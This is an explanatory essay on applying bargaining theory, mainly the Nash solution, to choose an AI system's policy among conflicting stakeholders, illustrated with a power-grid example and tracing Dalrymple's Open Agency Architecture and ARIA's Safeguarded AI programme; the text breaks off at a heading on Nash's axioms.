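# Settling stakeholder conflicts over an AI system's policy: bargaining solutions and disagreement points

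## The proposal and the conflict it is meant to settle

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to turn what it observes into actions. A system that many people depend on can follow only one policy at a time, but its stakeholders, the people it affects, often want different ones. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with opposed interests reach agreement, offers formal rules for choosing one outcome. In 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple proposed building a bargaining rule into the process that decides what a very powerful AI system does. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK, later made this one of the research aims of its Safeguarded AI programme.

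### A grid, two parties and three policies

Suppose an AI system will control a region's electricity whenever supply runs short. Two stakeholders, the company that operates the grid and the residents, have a say in how it does so. Engineers have prepared three policies. Policy A keeps little power in reserve and cuts residents off during a shortage. Policy B makes up the shortfall with power from a neighbouring region, whose inhabitants nobody has consulted. Policy C keeps large reserves that everyone on the grid shares, at a high cost that falls mostly on the operator.

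Each party rates how good a policy's results are for it with a number, called its utility. Nobody knows how severe the shortages will be, so the number is an average over the possible outcomes (an expected utility).

| Policy | Operator | Residents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: little reserve | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| B: neighbour's power | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| C: shared reserves | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |

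If the two sides cannot agree, the AI system stays switched off and each side gets a utility of 0. This fallback, (0, 0), is the disagreement point. A party's gain from a policy is its utility under that policy minus its utility at the disagreement point, so here each party's gain equals its utility.

Each policy can be drawn as a point, with the operator's utility on the horizontal axis and the residents' on the vertical axis. The parties can also agree to a lottery, which chooses among policies at random with stated probabilities. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so a coin toss between A and C is worth 65 to the operator and 55 to the residents. The feasible set contains every point that some policy or lottery can reach. LiCalzi, a management scholar in Venice, gives the standard definition of a bargaining problem as a pair (S, d), where S is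 a bounded, convex set of feasible utility pairs and d is a disagreement point inside it. Convex means that the line between any two points of S stays within S, an assumption usually justified by allowing lotteries. The model leaves out the reserves, the blackouts and the power lines, so two different disputes with the same S and d get the same answer.

B gives both sides more than a coin toss between A and C. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where neither side can gain without the other losing. In the grid, it consists of the lines from A to B and from B to C. A sensible negotiation ought to end on the frontier, but the operator will pull towards A and the residents towards C, and the frontier doesn't determine which point they should choose.

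John Nash proposed a stopping point in 1950. As the economists Rong and Roy summarise the result, he showed that exactly one pair in the feasible set survives if the rule for choosing it must have certain desirable properties. It is the pair that makes the product of the gains largest:

(operator's utility − operator's fallback) × (residents' utility − residents' fallback)

B has the highest product in the grid, at 4,800 against 2,700 for C and 2,000 for A. Lotteries have to be checked too. If a lottery picks A with probability p and B otherwise, the operator expects 80 + 20p and the residents expect 60 − 40p. The product is 4,800 − 2,000p − 800p², which falls as p rises. Mixing C into B with probability q gives (80 − 50q)(60 + 30q), or 4,800 − 600q − 1,500q², which also falls as q rises. So the Nash solution is B, with certainty.

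The product rises or falls in proportion to each side's gain, and moving from B to either A or C would lower it. Moving to A would raise the operator's gain by a quarter but cut the residents' by two thirds, and moving to C would raise the residents' gain by half but cut the operator's by five eighths.

Lotteries matter more when the middle option is missing. If the neighbouring region refused to supply power, only A and C would be left, and C would have the larger product. A lottery that picks A three times in seven and C four times in seven is worth 60 to each side, and its product of 3,600 is higher than that of either option alone. A bargaining rule may therefore require an AI system's owners to choose a policy at random, and someone has to make sure that the draw is fair.

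### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a blog post of December 2022, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, asked how to build an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without causing a catastrophe itself. He proposed separating several jobs that one large neural network might otherwise do all at once. The first is to learn how the world works and find out what people want, the second is to plan using that information, and the third is to act in real time.

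For the grid, AI services that Dalrymple called modellers would write a formal model of demand, weather, equipment failures and their effects on homes and hospitals, in a form that humans can read and check much as programmers review each other's code. The formal model would be a family of models that assign different probabilities, and Dalrymple hoped the family would be wide enough to include one that matches reality.

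Other AI services, called elicitors, help each stakeholder write down what it wants in the formal language of that model. Each such want is called a desideratum. Some elicitors test the draft list by looking for courses of events that satisfy every desideratum but that people would hate. For example, if the residents had asked only that no home lose power for more than two hours a day, such an elicitor might show them a policy that cuts power to the same street for one hour and fifty-nine minutes every evening.

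The next step is training. Reinforcement learning, which shapes a system's behaviour through rewards, searches for policies that score well under various weightings of the stated preferences, while a simulator with formal guarantees supplies ways the current policy could go wrong. Suppose the reward is w times the operator's utility plus (1 − w) times the residents'. Training with any w above two thirds produces A, any w between three eighths and two thirds produces B, and any smaller w produces C. An engineer who fixed one weighting before training would therefore settle the whole dispute, possibly without noticing. Training under many weightings instead produces a set of policies to choose from.

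The bargaining solver then calculates what deploying each policy on the menu would be worth to each stakeholder, and selects a Pareto-optimal "bargaining solution". Dalrymple wanted any randomness to come from a source that outsiders can verify, and named drand, a public service that publishes random numbers, as an example. Finally, the stakeholders read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively whether to deploy it.

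Dalrymple did not say in the post which of the several bargaining solutions he meant. Five months later, he, Deger Turan, Tantum Collins and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie named Nash bargaining in a roadmap for a prototype that the AI Objectives Institute put forward in May 2023. They described automated Nash bargaining as a promising way to turn individual preferences into a group decision, and reported that Dalrymple had already written some code for two parties.

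Their solver works in two stages. The first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a dense enough sample of them. The second searches for the probabilities over that list that maximize the Nash product. For the grid, the first stage would return A, B and C, and the second would give them probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. Dalrymple's code used "Random Dictator" as its disagreement point, meaning that if talks fail, a randomly chosen party gets its favourite policy. In the grid that is the coin toss between A and C, so the parties would bargain from (65, 55) rather than (0, 0). The roadmap leaves cases with more than two parties for future work. It lists safer smart grids, funding allocation and participatory budgeting among the hoped-for early uses.

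### Dalrymple's reasons for bargaining

The fullest argument for making a bargain central to the plan is in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explainer from April 2023. Dalrymple proofread the explainer and wrote most of the annex. His first reason is that the people now racing to build powerful AI will find it easier to join a coalition and build a safer system together if there is a good account of how the coalition will govern the result, in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo.

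The Nash rule fits that promise well because it considers only outcomes in which no party does worse than its fallback. But the promise gives a party reason to settle only if its fallback looks bad. Dalrymple acknowledges that decision-makers have to believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of catastrophe. In the grid, an operator certain that it could impose policy A on its own expects 100 and has no reason to settle for the 80 it would get from B. If it thinks the attempt has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a collapse worth 0, it expects 70, and B becomes attractive. Dalrymple thought this fear was already widespread among the relevant people, but admitted he was more optimistic about this than some.

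He also thought that bargaining would make regulation easier to argue for. A government that imposed an architecture of this kind, or restricted access to computing power to bring it about, could defend the move as fair and publicly beneficial as well as technically safer. Bargaining would also give people a goal to work toward, whereas most talk of AI risk is only about what to avoid. Much of this argument depends on who takes part, because a bargain between the wrong parties is unfair however well the solver works. He acknowledged that the approach requires saying "something substantive" about who gets to be a stakeholder with high bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates.

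A further reason is that the architecture is supposed to get by without a full theory of human values. Dalrymple argued this in the comments under his 2022 post, though about written specifications in general rather than the solver. He wanted a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compared this to law, which has reduced bad outcomes by drawing bright lines around some of them. He wrote that he was not trying to implement coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. One objection is that people are poor judges of formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so relying directly on their informal judgement might be safer. Dalrymple answered that informal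 judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that large companies already get humans to review billions of lines of code.

This is a plausible case for a stopgap, and Dalrymple offered it as one, conceding that something closer to real value learning would be needed in the long run. He also expected, in the annex to the explainer, that the architecture could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. Its rules would forbid the system to cross certain boundaries, including a person's body, and cancer develops inside the body. Kolly and Segerie add that most desiderata would be prohibitions of this kind. Limiting stakeholders to a short list of permitted requests reduces both what they can disagree about and what they can gain.

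### Four doubts

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan but also called it crazy. One of their criticisms is headed "Political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a goal that captures what people want. The plan has stakeholders negotiate instead of solving that problem, and Kolly and Segerie expected the negotiation to be politically hard to organise. They asked four questions about it.

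The first question is who the stakeholders would be. Their list of possibilities includes countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations and people who do not exist yet. The answer is already open to dispute in the grid, because policy B wins with the help of neighbours who have no row in the table.

They next ask how the stakeholders would be represented. In the example, "the residents" are a single row with a single number, 60 for policy B. That row covers both a family that keeps a ventilator running at home and a household with its own generator, so whoever speaks for them must decide how much a short blackout would harm them jointly.

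The product in the table gives equal weight to the gains of one company and those of perhaps a million people. Nash's formula can give one side's gain a larger exponent, its bargaining weight, but it does not determine how large that exponent should be.

The last question is how to evaluate each stakeholder's gains and losses in every scenario. Changing one cell of the table shows how much the agreement depends on these evaluations. Suppose policy C is worth 50 to the operator instead of 30. The Nash solution then changes from B alone to a lottery that picks C one time in three and B otherwise. The lottery is worth 70 to each side, so its product is 4,900. The residents' utility rises from 60 to 70 because somebody measured the operator's costs differently.

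The solver cannot start without all four answers, so a better solver would not remove the doubts. Kolly and Segerie hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that adversarial testing would expose harmful desiderata, but they still judged the robustness of the approach uncertain. Under the schedule in their annex, AI laboratories would jointly commit to the architecture in late 2024 or 2025. One of the prerequisites was a fully worked-out bargaining mechanism.

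### From blog post to research programme

The laboratories made no such commitment, but ARIA hired Dalrymple as a programme director, and in early 2024 he launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million in funding. In March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 post calling it largely outdated. He said that he no longer used "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, although he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture. The programme's main component was now a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another AI system will stay within an agreed specification and produces mathematical guarantees that it will.

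Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, noticed quickly. On 31 January, Heitzig (2024) wrote to a mailing list of these researchers, in a message titled *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, that Dalrymple had personally expressed interest in working with them.

Dalrymple (2024) kept the bargaining step in a looser form in *Safeguarded AI*, version 1.1 of the programme's thesis. The solver, which in 2022 was a component that selects the policy, became one of several topics on which social scientists would advise. It was now part of a strand of work on "sociotechnical integration", which was to develop processes for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" for training AI on several objectives at once, and make go/no-go decisions about each deployment. Dalrymple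 wrote that the strand was necessary because a recipe for AI systems that reliably obey arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the specifications do not reflect everyone affected. His candidates for a first demonstration included balancing electricity grids.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued in October 2024, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months and set out five open problems. One was to determine which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. The call suggests two routes, which differ in when the compromise happens.

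One route is to combine the stakeholders' specifications before searching for a policy. These could be "reach-avoid" specifications, which require a system to reach one set of states while staying out of another, such as restoring full supply by midnight without ever overloading a line. A method of this kind would merge several specifications into a single function that scores any course of events, then train a policy against that score. The other route, which is closer to the 2022 design, uses multi-objective reinforcement learning on recorded data to explore the Pareto frontier and converge on the policy that the bargaining solution selects. ARIA asked for this to take "a reasonable number of iterations", which is sensible because each new point on the frontier can require more training.

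Six teams won funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this strand lists their projects:

- law-following AI (Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI)
- better formal models of society (Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute)
- governance of organisations that do advanced AI research (Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations)
- safety verification that preserves privacy (Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center)
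- aggregating safety preferences by social choice methods (Markus Brill, University of Warwick)
- deliberative AI specifications (Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation)

None of the titles mentions bargaining. Brill's project, which Heitzig joined, comes nearest.

Dalrymple had planned to spend £18 million on a single organisation that would build the machine-learning half of the system, including the training of policies, but he stopped the selection just before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would probably arrive anyway. The change mattered for the bargaining step because the 2024 thesis had justified bargaining solutions as an aid to training on several objectives, and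 the programme no longer had its own team to do that training.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. Her *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, moves the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also reports that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely, and turns the programme towards making society more resilient. That weakens Dalrymple's first reason for bargaining, which was that it would attract a coalition of rivals. Yet she keeps "quantitative bargaining solutions" by name, now as a way to aggregate stakeholders' preferences about risks and safety specifications, and extends the aim to cases where information about those preferences is partial or uncertain. Energy-system dispatch is still on the list of possible applications, and the bargain she describes looks much more like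 the dispute over the grid than a treaty between AI powers.

### What has been built

Very little of the bargaining step exists as software. The only piece that Dalrymple or ARIA has described appears to be the two-party code from 2023. About two years after the explainer came out, one of its two writers reviewed it, praising Dalrymple's success in building coalitions but saying the complete lack of prototypes was the biggest worry. Even the toy version in a video game that the explainer had proposed as an early project had not appeared.

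Theoretical work has gone further on a related problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which Brill wrote with two other members of the funded team and three other researchers, studies collective consent, or which options a society should allow at all. One of its opening examples is operators of autonomous energy grids, who must decide what the system may do without human approval. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which options are acceptable. The result is a set of permitted options, which may include all of them or none. One of the paper's rules protects minorities by letting a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. That share must exceed one minus the group's fraction of the population.

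In the grid case, with the operator and the residents as one voter each, the rule gives each side a limited veto. Each side is half the population, so it can block an option it finds unacceptable if it prefers more than half of all the options to that one. The residents can therefore block A, because they prefer the other two policies, and the operator can block C for the same reason. Neither can block B, even if both dislike it, because each prefers only one policy to it. If both use their vetoes, only B remains, which is also the policy that maximizes the Nash product. If both find all three policies acceptable, all three remain permitted, and Dong and colleagues leave the choice among them to whoever decides next.

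## Measuring what each stakeholder wants and which policies are possible

The six utilities in the grid table are derived from what the stakeholders want. A desideratum such as "no home should lose power for more than two hours a day" begins as a test that a course of events passes or fails, or as a quantity like hours without power. The bargaining solver also needs a measure of how much the stakeholder minds each result, and the likelihood of each result under each policy. The formal model of the grid supplies the likelihoods. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance of a harsh winter, in which policy A would leave the residents as badly off as having no AI system, a utility of 0. If they rate a mild winter under A at 50, then A is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20 to them, as in the table.

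### From wishes to numbers

Economists get such ratings with a method called the standard gamble. An interviewer offers the operator a choice between policy B for certain and a gamble that brings A, the operator's favourite, with some probability and the fallback otherwise. The operator takes B when the chance of A is 50 per cent and gambles when it is 95 per cent. The interviewer narrows the range until the operator is indifferent. If that happens at an 80 per cent chance of A, B gets a utility of 80 on a scale where A is 100 and the fallback is 0. The residents' highest rating is 90, for C, so their 60 for B means that they are indifferent between B and a gamble with a two-in-three chance of C and the fallback otherwise.

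The two scales have no unit in common. The residents' 60 doesn't mean that B pleases them less than it pleases the operator, because each interview compared only one party's own options. The interviewer could have run the operator's scale up to 1,000, making its scores 1,000, 800 and 300. Adding the two parties' scores would then favour A by 1,020 to 860, whereas the original scores favour B by 140 to 120. The Nash product of every policy would be ten times larger, so B would still win.

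The answers also reflect how a party feels about risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two parties divide a pie. One values a share at its size, and the other, who is cautious, values it at the square root of its size. Half the pie is worth 0.71 to the cautious party, so it would give up a certain half only for at least a 71 per cent chance of the whole pie. The Nash solution gives the cautious party only a third, because a small slice already brings it most of the benefit.

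Most stakeholders have several goals and must combine them into one number. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) shows a problem that can arise without this step. In one of their cases, two parties choose a spot on a map, and each wants to be close to two places of its own. Any spot on the line between a party's two places is Pareto-optimal for that party, but the two lines are parallel, so no spot is Pareto-optimal for both. Zhao, Xu and Luo let each party state how far it will move from its own Pareto-optimal set, and they score the results with a Nash product. They prefer the product to an average because an average can improve while one party does much worse.

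An error in one of the utilities can be harmless or decisive, depending on which number is wrong. The operator's figure for B could be anywhere from 60 to 100 and the Nash solution would still be B. But if its figure for C were above 40, instead of the 30 in the table, the solver would start mixing C in. If the figure for B were just below 60, a lottery between A and C could give both parties more than B does, so the solver would replace B with a lottery that picks A three times in seven. The utilities would barely change, since that lottery is worth 60 to each side, but the neighbouring region would have either its whole shortfall covered or no supply at all, depending on the draw.

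Multiplying all of a party's utilities by the same positive number, including its utility from disagreement, doesn't change the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but a nonlinear change to the scale can. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two parties must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. One wants 0 and has a loss of x², the other wants 1 and has a loss of (x − 1)², and each has a loss of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is one half. If the first party's losses are squared, so that x² becomes x⁴, that party still ranks every option the same way, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, moves to about 0.62. The first party does worse because its losses now look smaller than they are. This kind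 of distortion can occur when engineers fit utilities to people's choices between pairs of options, or when a party exaggerates.

### Finding the feasible set

The grid example has three policies, but a real controller would have far more. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (how full the reserves are, how high demand is), actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A controller with 100 states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

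Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a system on several rewards at once, here one for each stakeholder. Garrido-Merchán describes how closely this matches a bargaining problem. The feasible set is the combinations of average reward that some policy can achieve, and a bargaining solution is one formula for turning such a combination into a single score. Bargaining adds a disagreement point, which a designer has to specify but "usually leaves implicit". In practice, the disagreement point is then zero on each reward scale, wherever that zero happens to be.

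The shape of the feasible set is known exactly for some systems. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study systems that run indefinitely, have finitely many states and actions, and settle into one recurring set of states under any policy. For these systems, the feasible set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state. If a rule's score improves whenever one stakeholder gains and nobody loses, its best point can be reached by mixing no more deterministic policies than there are stakeholders.

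A controller can reach the points between two neighbouring corners by randomising as it runs, instead of picking one policy at random at the start. Suppose two policies differ only in what they do when reserves are half empty on a cold evening, with one importing power and the other cutting supply. The controller can toss a weighted coin each time that state comes up. The right weight depends on how often each policy reaches the state. If the importing policy gets there twice as often as the other, the controller must import two times in three to get a result halfway between the two.

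Repeating the lottery also makes the compromise easier to defend. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, distinguish between scoring the parties' average results and averaging the scores of individual runs. The lottery between A and C gives average results of 60 and 60, with a product of 3,600. But A alone scores 2,000 and C alone 2,700, so the average score is only 2,400, and choosing C outright looks better. The first calculation suits a policy that runs many times, so that results accumulate, and the second suits a single run. The 3,600 is therefore much harder to justify for a grid that draws A or C once for its whole working life than for one that draws again every week.

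The common way to find the frontier is to train for many weightings of the rewards. Some methods build up a set of policies, and others train a single policy that takes the weighting as an input (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *MODULI*). *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2026) builds up a set, picking the weightings during training by looking for directions that improve every objective at once. Methods that learn only from recorded data can leave gaps in the frontier where the data lack some weightings, and *MODULI* is designed to fill these gaps.

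Even a perfect sweep over reward weights reliably finds only the corners of the feasible set. If B is unavailable and the two rewards get equal weight, A and C both score 60, and so does every lottery between them, so the training objective doesn't favor the fair lottery over either extreme.

Searching for the bargaining point directly avoids this, but ordinary reinforcement learning can't do it, because it relies on adding up rewards over time and a product of totals doesn't break down into a sum over steps. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead optimizes over how often the system visits each state and takes each action. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the parties' expected rewards, which is equivalent to maximizing their product. The method sets the weights as it learns, giving each party a weight of one divided by its expected reward. At B the weights would be 1/80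 and 1/60, so the operator would have 3/7 of the total weight, or about 0.43. This is within the range of 3/8 to 2/3 in which training on a weighted sum produces B.

In one test, FairDICE learned from 300 recorded runs of random movement to navigate four rooms containing three goals, each with its own reward. Maximizing the total reward sent it to the nearest goal and earned 0.086. Maximizing the product of the rewards spread its visits almost evenly among the goals and earned 0.082, about 5 per cent less, while a fairness index on which 1 means perfect equality rose from 0.50 to 0.996. The method multiplies raw rewards without subtracting a fallback, but a designer could replace each party's reward with its gain over its fallback and the mathematics would still hold. The method also penalizes policies that stray from the recorded data, so a controller that learned from the operator's dispatch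 records would lean towards the operator's habits and subtly favour the operator.

Where engineers have a complete model of the system, they can calculate the feasible set and steer towards a chosen point. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works backwards from the final states to find which average totals are reachable from each state. The user names a target region, and at every step the system picks actions that keep the region within reach. The method guarantees that the average totals land there. It requires a finite model in which no state recurs, and a grid model could meet this condition by including the hour in the state. A bargaining solver could give such a system the point (80, 60) as its target, and the system would have no incentive to push either number further.

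### The cost of adding parties

The number of weightings to test grows quickly with the number of parties. In steps of one tenth, two parties need 11 weightings, three need 66, five need 1,001 and ten need 92,378, and each may require a training run. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calls exact methods intractable for high-dimensional problems and says that approximations still take a lot of computation when there are many objectives. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), by contrast, performance on a resource-allocation task held fairly steady as the number of objectives quadrupled. But the objectives were simple, and because computing the true frontier would have taken too long, the test used the share of resources spent as a proxy for closeness to it.

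FairDICE needs only one extra number per party. Another way to save effort is to compute a few policies that suit many rules. Kim, Moondra and colleagues build portfolios of policies for a family of rules, from one based only on the worst-off party, through the Nash product, to the plain sum. For every rule in the family, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a set fraction of the best possible score. The bound on the portfolio's size depends on that fraction and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, and it does not grow with the number of parties. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough for a fraction of 60 per cent. That guarantee is loose, but stakeholders could look at three concrete policies before they argue about rules.

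Errors in estimating what the parties want also lead to errors in the estimated frontier. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that policies optimal for objectives learned from people's preferences are close to Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, within a margin that grows with the learning error. However, a policy can be close to the frontier and still be far from the right point on it.

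### Ranking policies instead of scoring them

Because the numbers are so fragile, it makes sense to use a method that needs less information. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use only the order in which each party ranks the policies, so the parties' scales don't matter. Nobody could rank 3¹⁰⁰ policies one at a time, so they use volume instead. Each policy, including those that randomise, corresponds to a point recording how often the system is in each state and takes each action there. These points form a polytope, and a policy's rank for a party is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the party likes no better than that one.

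The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank among the parties is highest. However many parties there are, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies for every party, and no better guarantee holds in general. The proof starts from the polytope's centre of mass. Each party's preferences divide the polytope with a flat cut, and by Grünbaum's theorem any flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on either side. The centre of mass does not depend on the parties' preferences, so the algorithm raises the required rank until it reaches the highest level that some policy can meet for every party. It then picks the policy with the largest total reward among those that meet it.

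Alamdari and colleagues tested this on a problem with 243 possible states, in which an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five parties each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for an incident varied arbitrarily in size. The researchers scored the results for each party from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
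| Largest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The Borda count adds up the parties' ranks. The largest-sum rule did so badly because it nearly ignored one party. This was a somewhat unfair test of that rule, since the arbitrary penalties were bound to distort its result. The comparison also leaves out a rule that maximizes the Nash product of gains, which differences in scale would not have affected. Each rule ran in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling random policies, but the method would need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of parties, states or actions. Some familiar voting rules are much harder to compute. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can find even a good approximation to the policy that the most parties consider their favourite.

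The same paper adapts the proportional veto core, which limits each group's veto according to its size, much like the blocking rule of Dong and colleagues. The adapted version measures the alternatives by volume. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) builds on that idea to choose, from a practically unlimited supply of statements, one that a divided population can share.

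Measuring by volume also has problems. Most random policies for running a grid are terrible, so a policy that beats 37 per cent of them may still be bad for the residents. Volumes also depend on how engineers describe the system. If they split "import power" into two actions, one for each of two identical cables, a random policy will import more often and every stakeholder's ranks will shift. The method also has no fallback, so the winning policy could leave a party worse off than no agreement would.

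### Asking only for directions

Gupta and colleagues design a mediator that doesn't know the parties' utilities or full rankings. It proposes a setting, such as a level of reserves and a level of imports, and asks each party which way it would like to move. The mediator can also infer this direction from simpler questions of the form "do you prefer this setting to the present one?"

They prove that no procedure with only this information can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every case. The example with x² and x⁴ shows why. In both versions, one party always says "towards 0" and the other always says "towards 1", so the mediator hears the same answers even though the solutions differ.

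Adding up the directions fails too, because in that example they cancel out wherever the mediator starts. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each party's direction by the distance from the current setting to that party's favourite. At x = 0.2, the party that wants 1 pulls with a strength of 0.8 and the other with 0.2, so the setting moves up until the pulls balance at one half. With smooth, strongly convex costs, the procedure always converges to points where no small change helps everyone. Rescaling a party's costs, even nonlinearly, does not affect the procedure as long as the party's ranking of settings stays the same.

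In a test with ten investors sharing a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, the mediator estimated directions from between 1 and 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step. Portfolios with more stocks required more comparisons. Even with very few comparisons, the typical result was closer than the starting point to the solution found with exact directions, though that is a modest standard. If each step required thousands of comparisons, software would have to answer them on the investors' behalf.

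The procedure also leaves out the disagreement point. Suppose the party that wants 0 could get a cost of 0.2 by walking away. The mediator would still settle on one half, where that party's cost is 0.25, so that party would have no reason to sign. The lack of a common unit is a problem here too, because the procedure compares distances between settings. If reserves are measured in megawatts and imports in pounds, the choice of units determines how much influence each party has.

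### The S-process

Dalrymple named the S-process as a rough model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses this procedure to allocate money, much of it from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. The fund appoints several recommenders to study the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing the value of the first dollar and how the value of further dollars falls as the grant grows. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving the next small sum to the applicant for whom that recommender's curves value it most, given what the applicants have already received. The funders decide how much money each recommender directs. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves, and the funders make the final decisions.

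Nobody has to compare one recommender's units with another's, because each person's curves guide only that person's share of the money. These separate shares also make the S-process different from bargaining. Suppose two recommenders direct $50,000 each. The first rates every dollar to project X at 10, to project Z at 8 and to project Y at 0. The second rates Y at 10, Z at 8 and X at 0. X and Y get $50,000 each, and each recommender values the outcome at 500,000. If they had pooled everything on Z, each would have valued the outcome at 800,000, and any of the usual bargaining solutions would have chosen that. The fund accepts such results on purpose, because it would rather back projects that somebody is excited about than projects that everybody finds acceptable.

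That is a reasonable way to run a charity, where a bad grant wastes only its own money, but it fits a single policy less well. The nearest equivalent for the grid would be to let the operator and the residents each run it half the time. This amounts to the coin toss between A and C, and both sides do better under B.

### Agreements that rest on contradictory beliefs

So far both parties have accepted the model's 60 per cent chance of a harsh winter. Suppose instead that the operator thinks the chance is 10 per cent and the residents think it is 90 per cent. A proposed policy D keeps no reserves but makes the operator pay the residents heavy compensation if the winter is harsh. Under D, the operator gets 100 and the residents 0 if the winter is mild, and the reverse if it is harsh. Each side therefore expects 90 by its own forecast. If B's results are the same in either winter, D beats it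 with a Nash product of 8,100 against 4,800.

The gain comes entirely from the parties' different forecasts, because D amounts to a bet between them that the AI system would settle by how it ran the grid. At any shared forecast, the two utilities under D add up to 100, so their product never exceeds 2,500. At the model's forecast of 60 per cent, D is worth 40 to the operator and 60 to the residents, while B gives the residents the same and the operator twice as much.

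Economists call this spurious unanimity. It matters for John Harsanyi's well-known argument for adding up utilities, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes. Harsanyi showed that if a decision-maker must prefer one uncertain prospect to another whenever everybody does, its utility must be a weighted combination of everybody's utilities. This condition seems harmless when all the parties assign the same probabilities, but here their probabilities differ, and it would require the AI system to choose D.

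Methods that require less than full utilities have the same problem. Alamdari and colleagues assume that everyone shares one model of how the system behaves, but they let beliefs shape each party's reward function, where nobody can check them separately. In the portfolio test of Gupta and colleagues, the investors forecast returns from records covering five days to eight years. The mediator balances the directions that follow from those forecasts without assessing which forecast is better.

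As a remedy, economists have proposed accepting a change only if some single forecast, applied to everyone, would leave all parties better off. The operator does better under D than under B only if the chance of a harsh winter is below 20 per cent, and the residents only if it is above 60 per cent, so D fails the test. Ordinary insurance passes, because a cautious homeowner and an insurer both gain even when they agree on the chance of a fire.

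A party that is confident in its forecast may resent having to use an official one, which is a reason to let each party bet on its own, as investors do. But an investor can sell a losing stock, while residents who bet wrongly on the winter can't get their reserves back in January. Letting each party keep its own forecast also has a lasting effect, because a policy that both parties consider optimal gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true.

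The Open Agency Architecture partly addresses this with a family of models, which can include both forecasts. If the solver scored each policy by its lowest average result for each party across the family, D would be worth 10 to each side and B would still be worth 80 and 60. This scoring would also lower the score of any policy whose benefits depend on a disputed forecast, including some good ones, and the people who choose how wide the family is would determine how many policies are affected. The scoring would also have to cover the fallback, about which the parties may disagree just as sharply.

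## Choosing the rule that picks one policy

If the operator and the residents accept one forecast and the six utilities in the grid table, the frontier runs from A through B to C, and the solver needs a rule for picking one point on it. Arguing about the point itself would only repeat the parties' dispute. Nash instead asked which properties a good rule should have in every dispute. A rule F takes any bargaining problem (S, d) and returns one feasible point, F(S, d).

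### Nash's axioms

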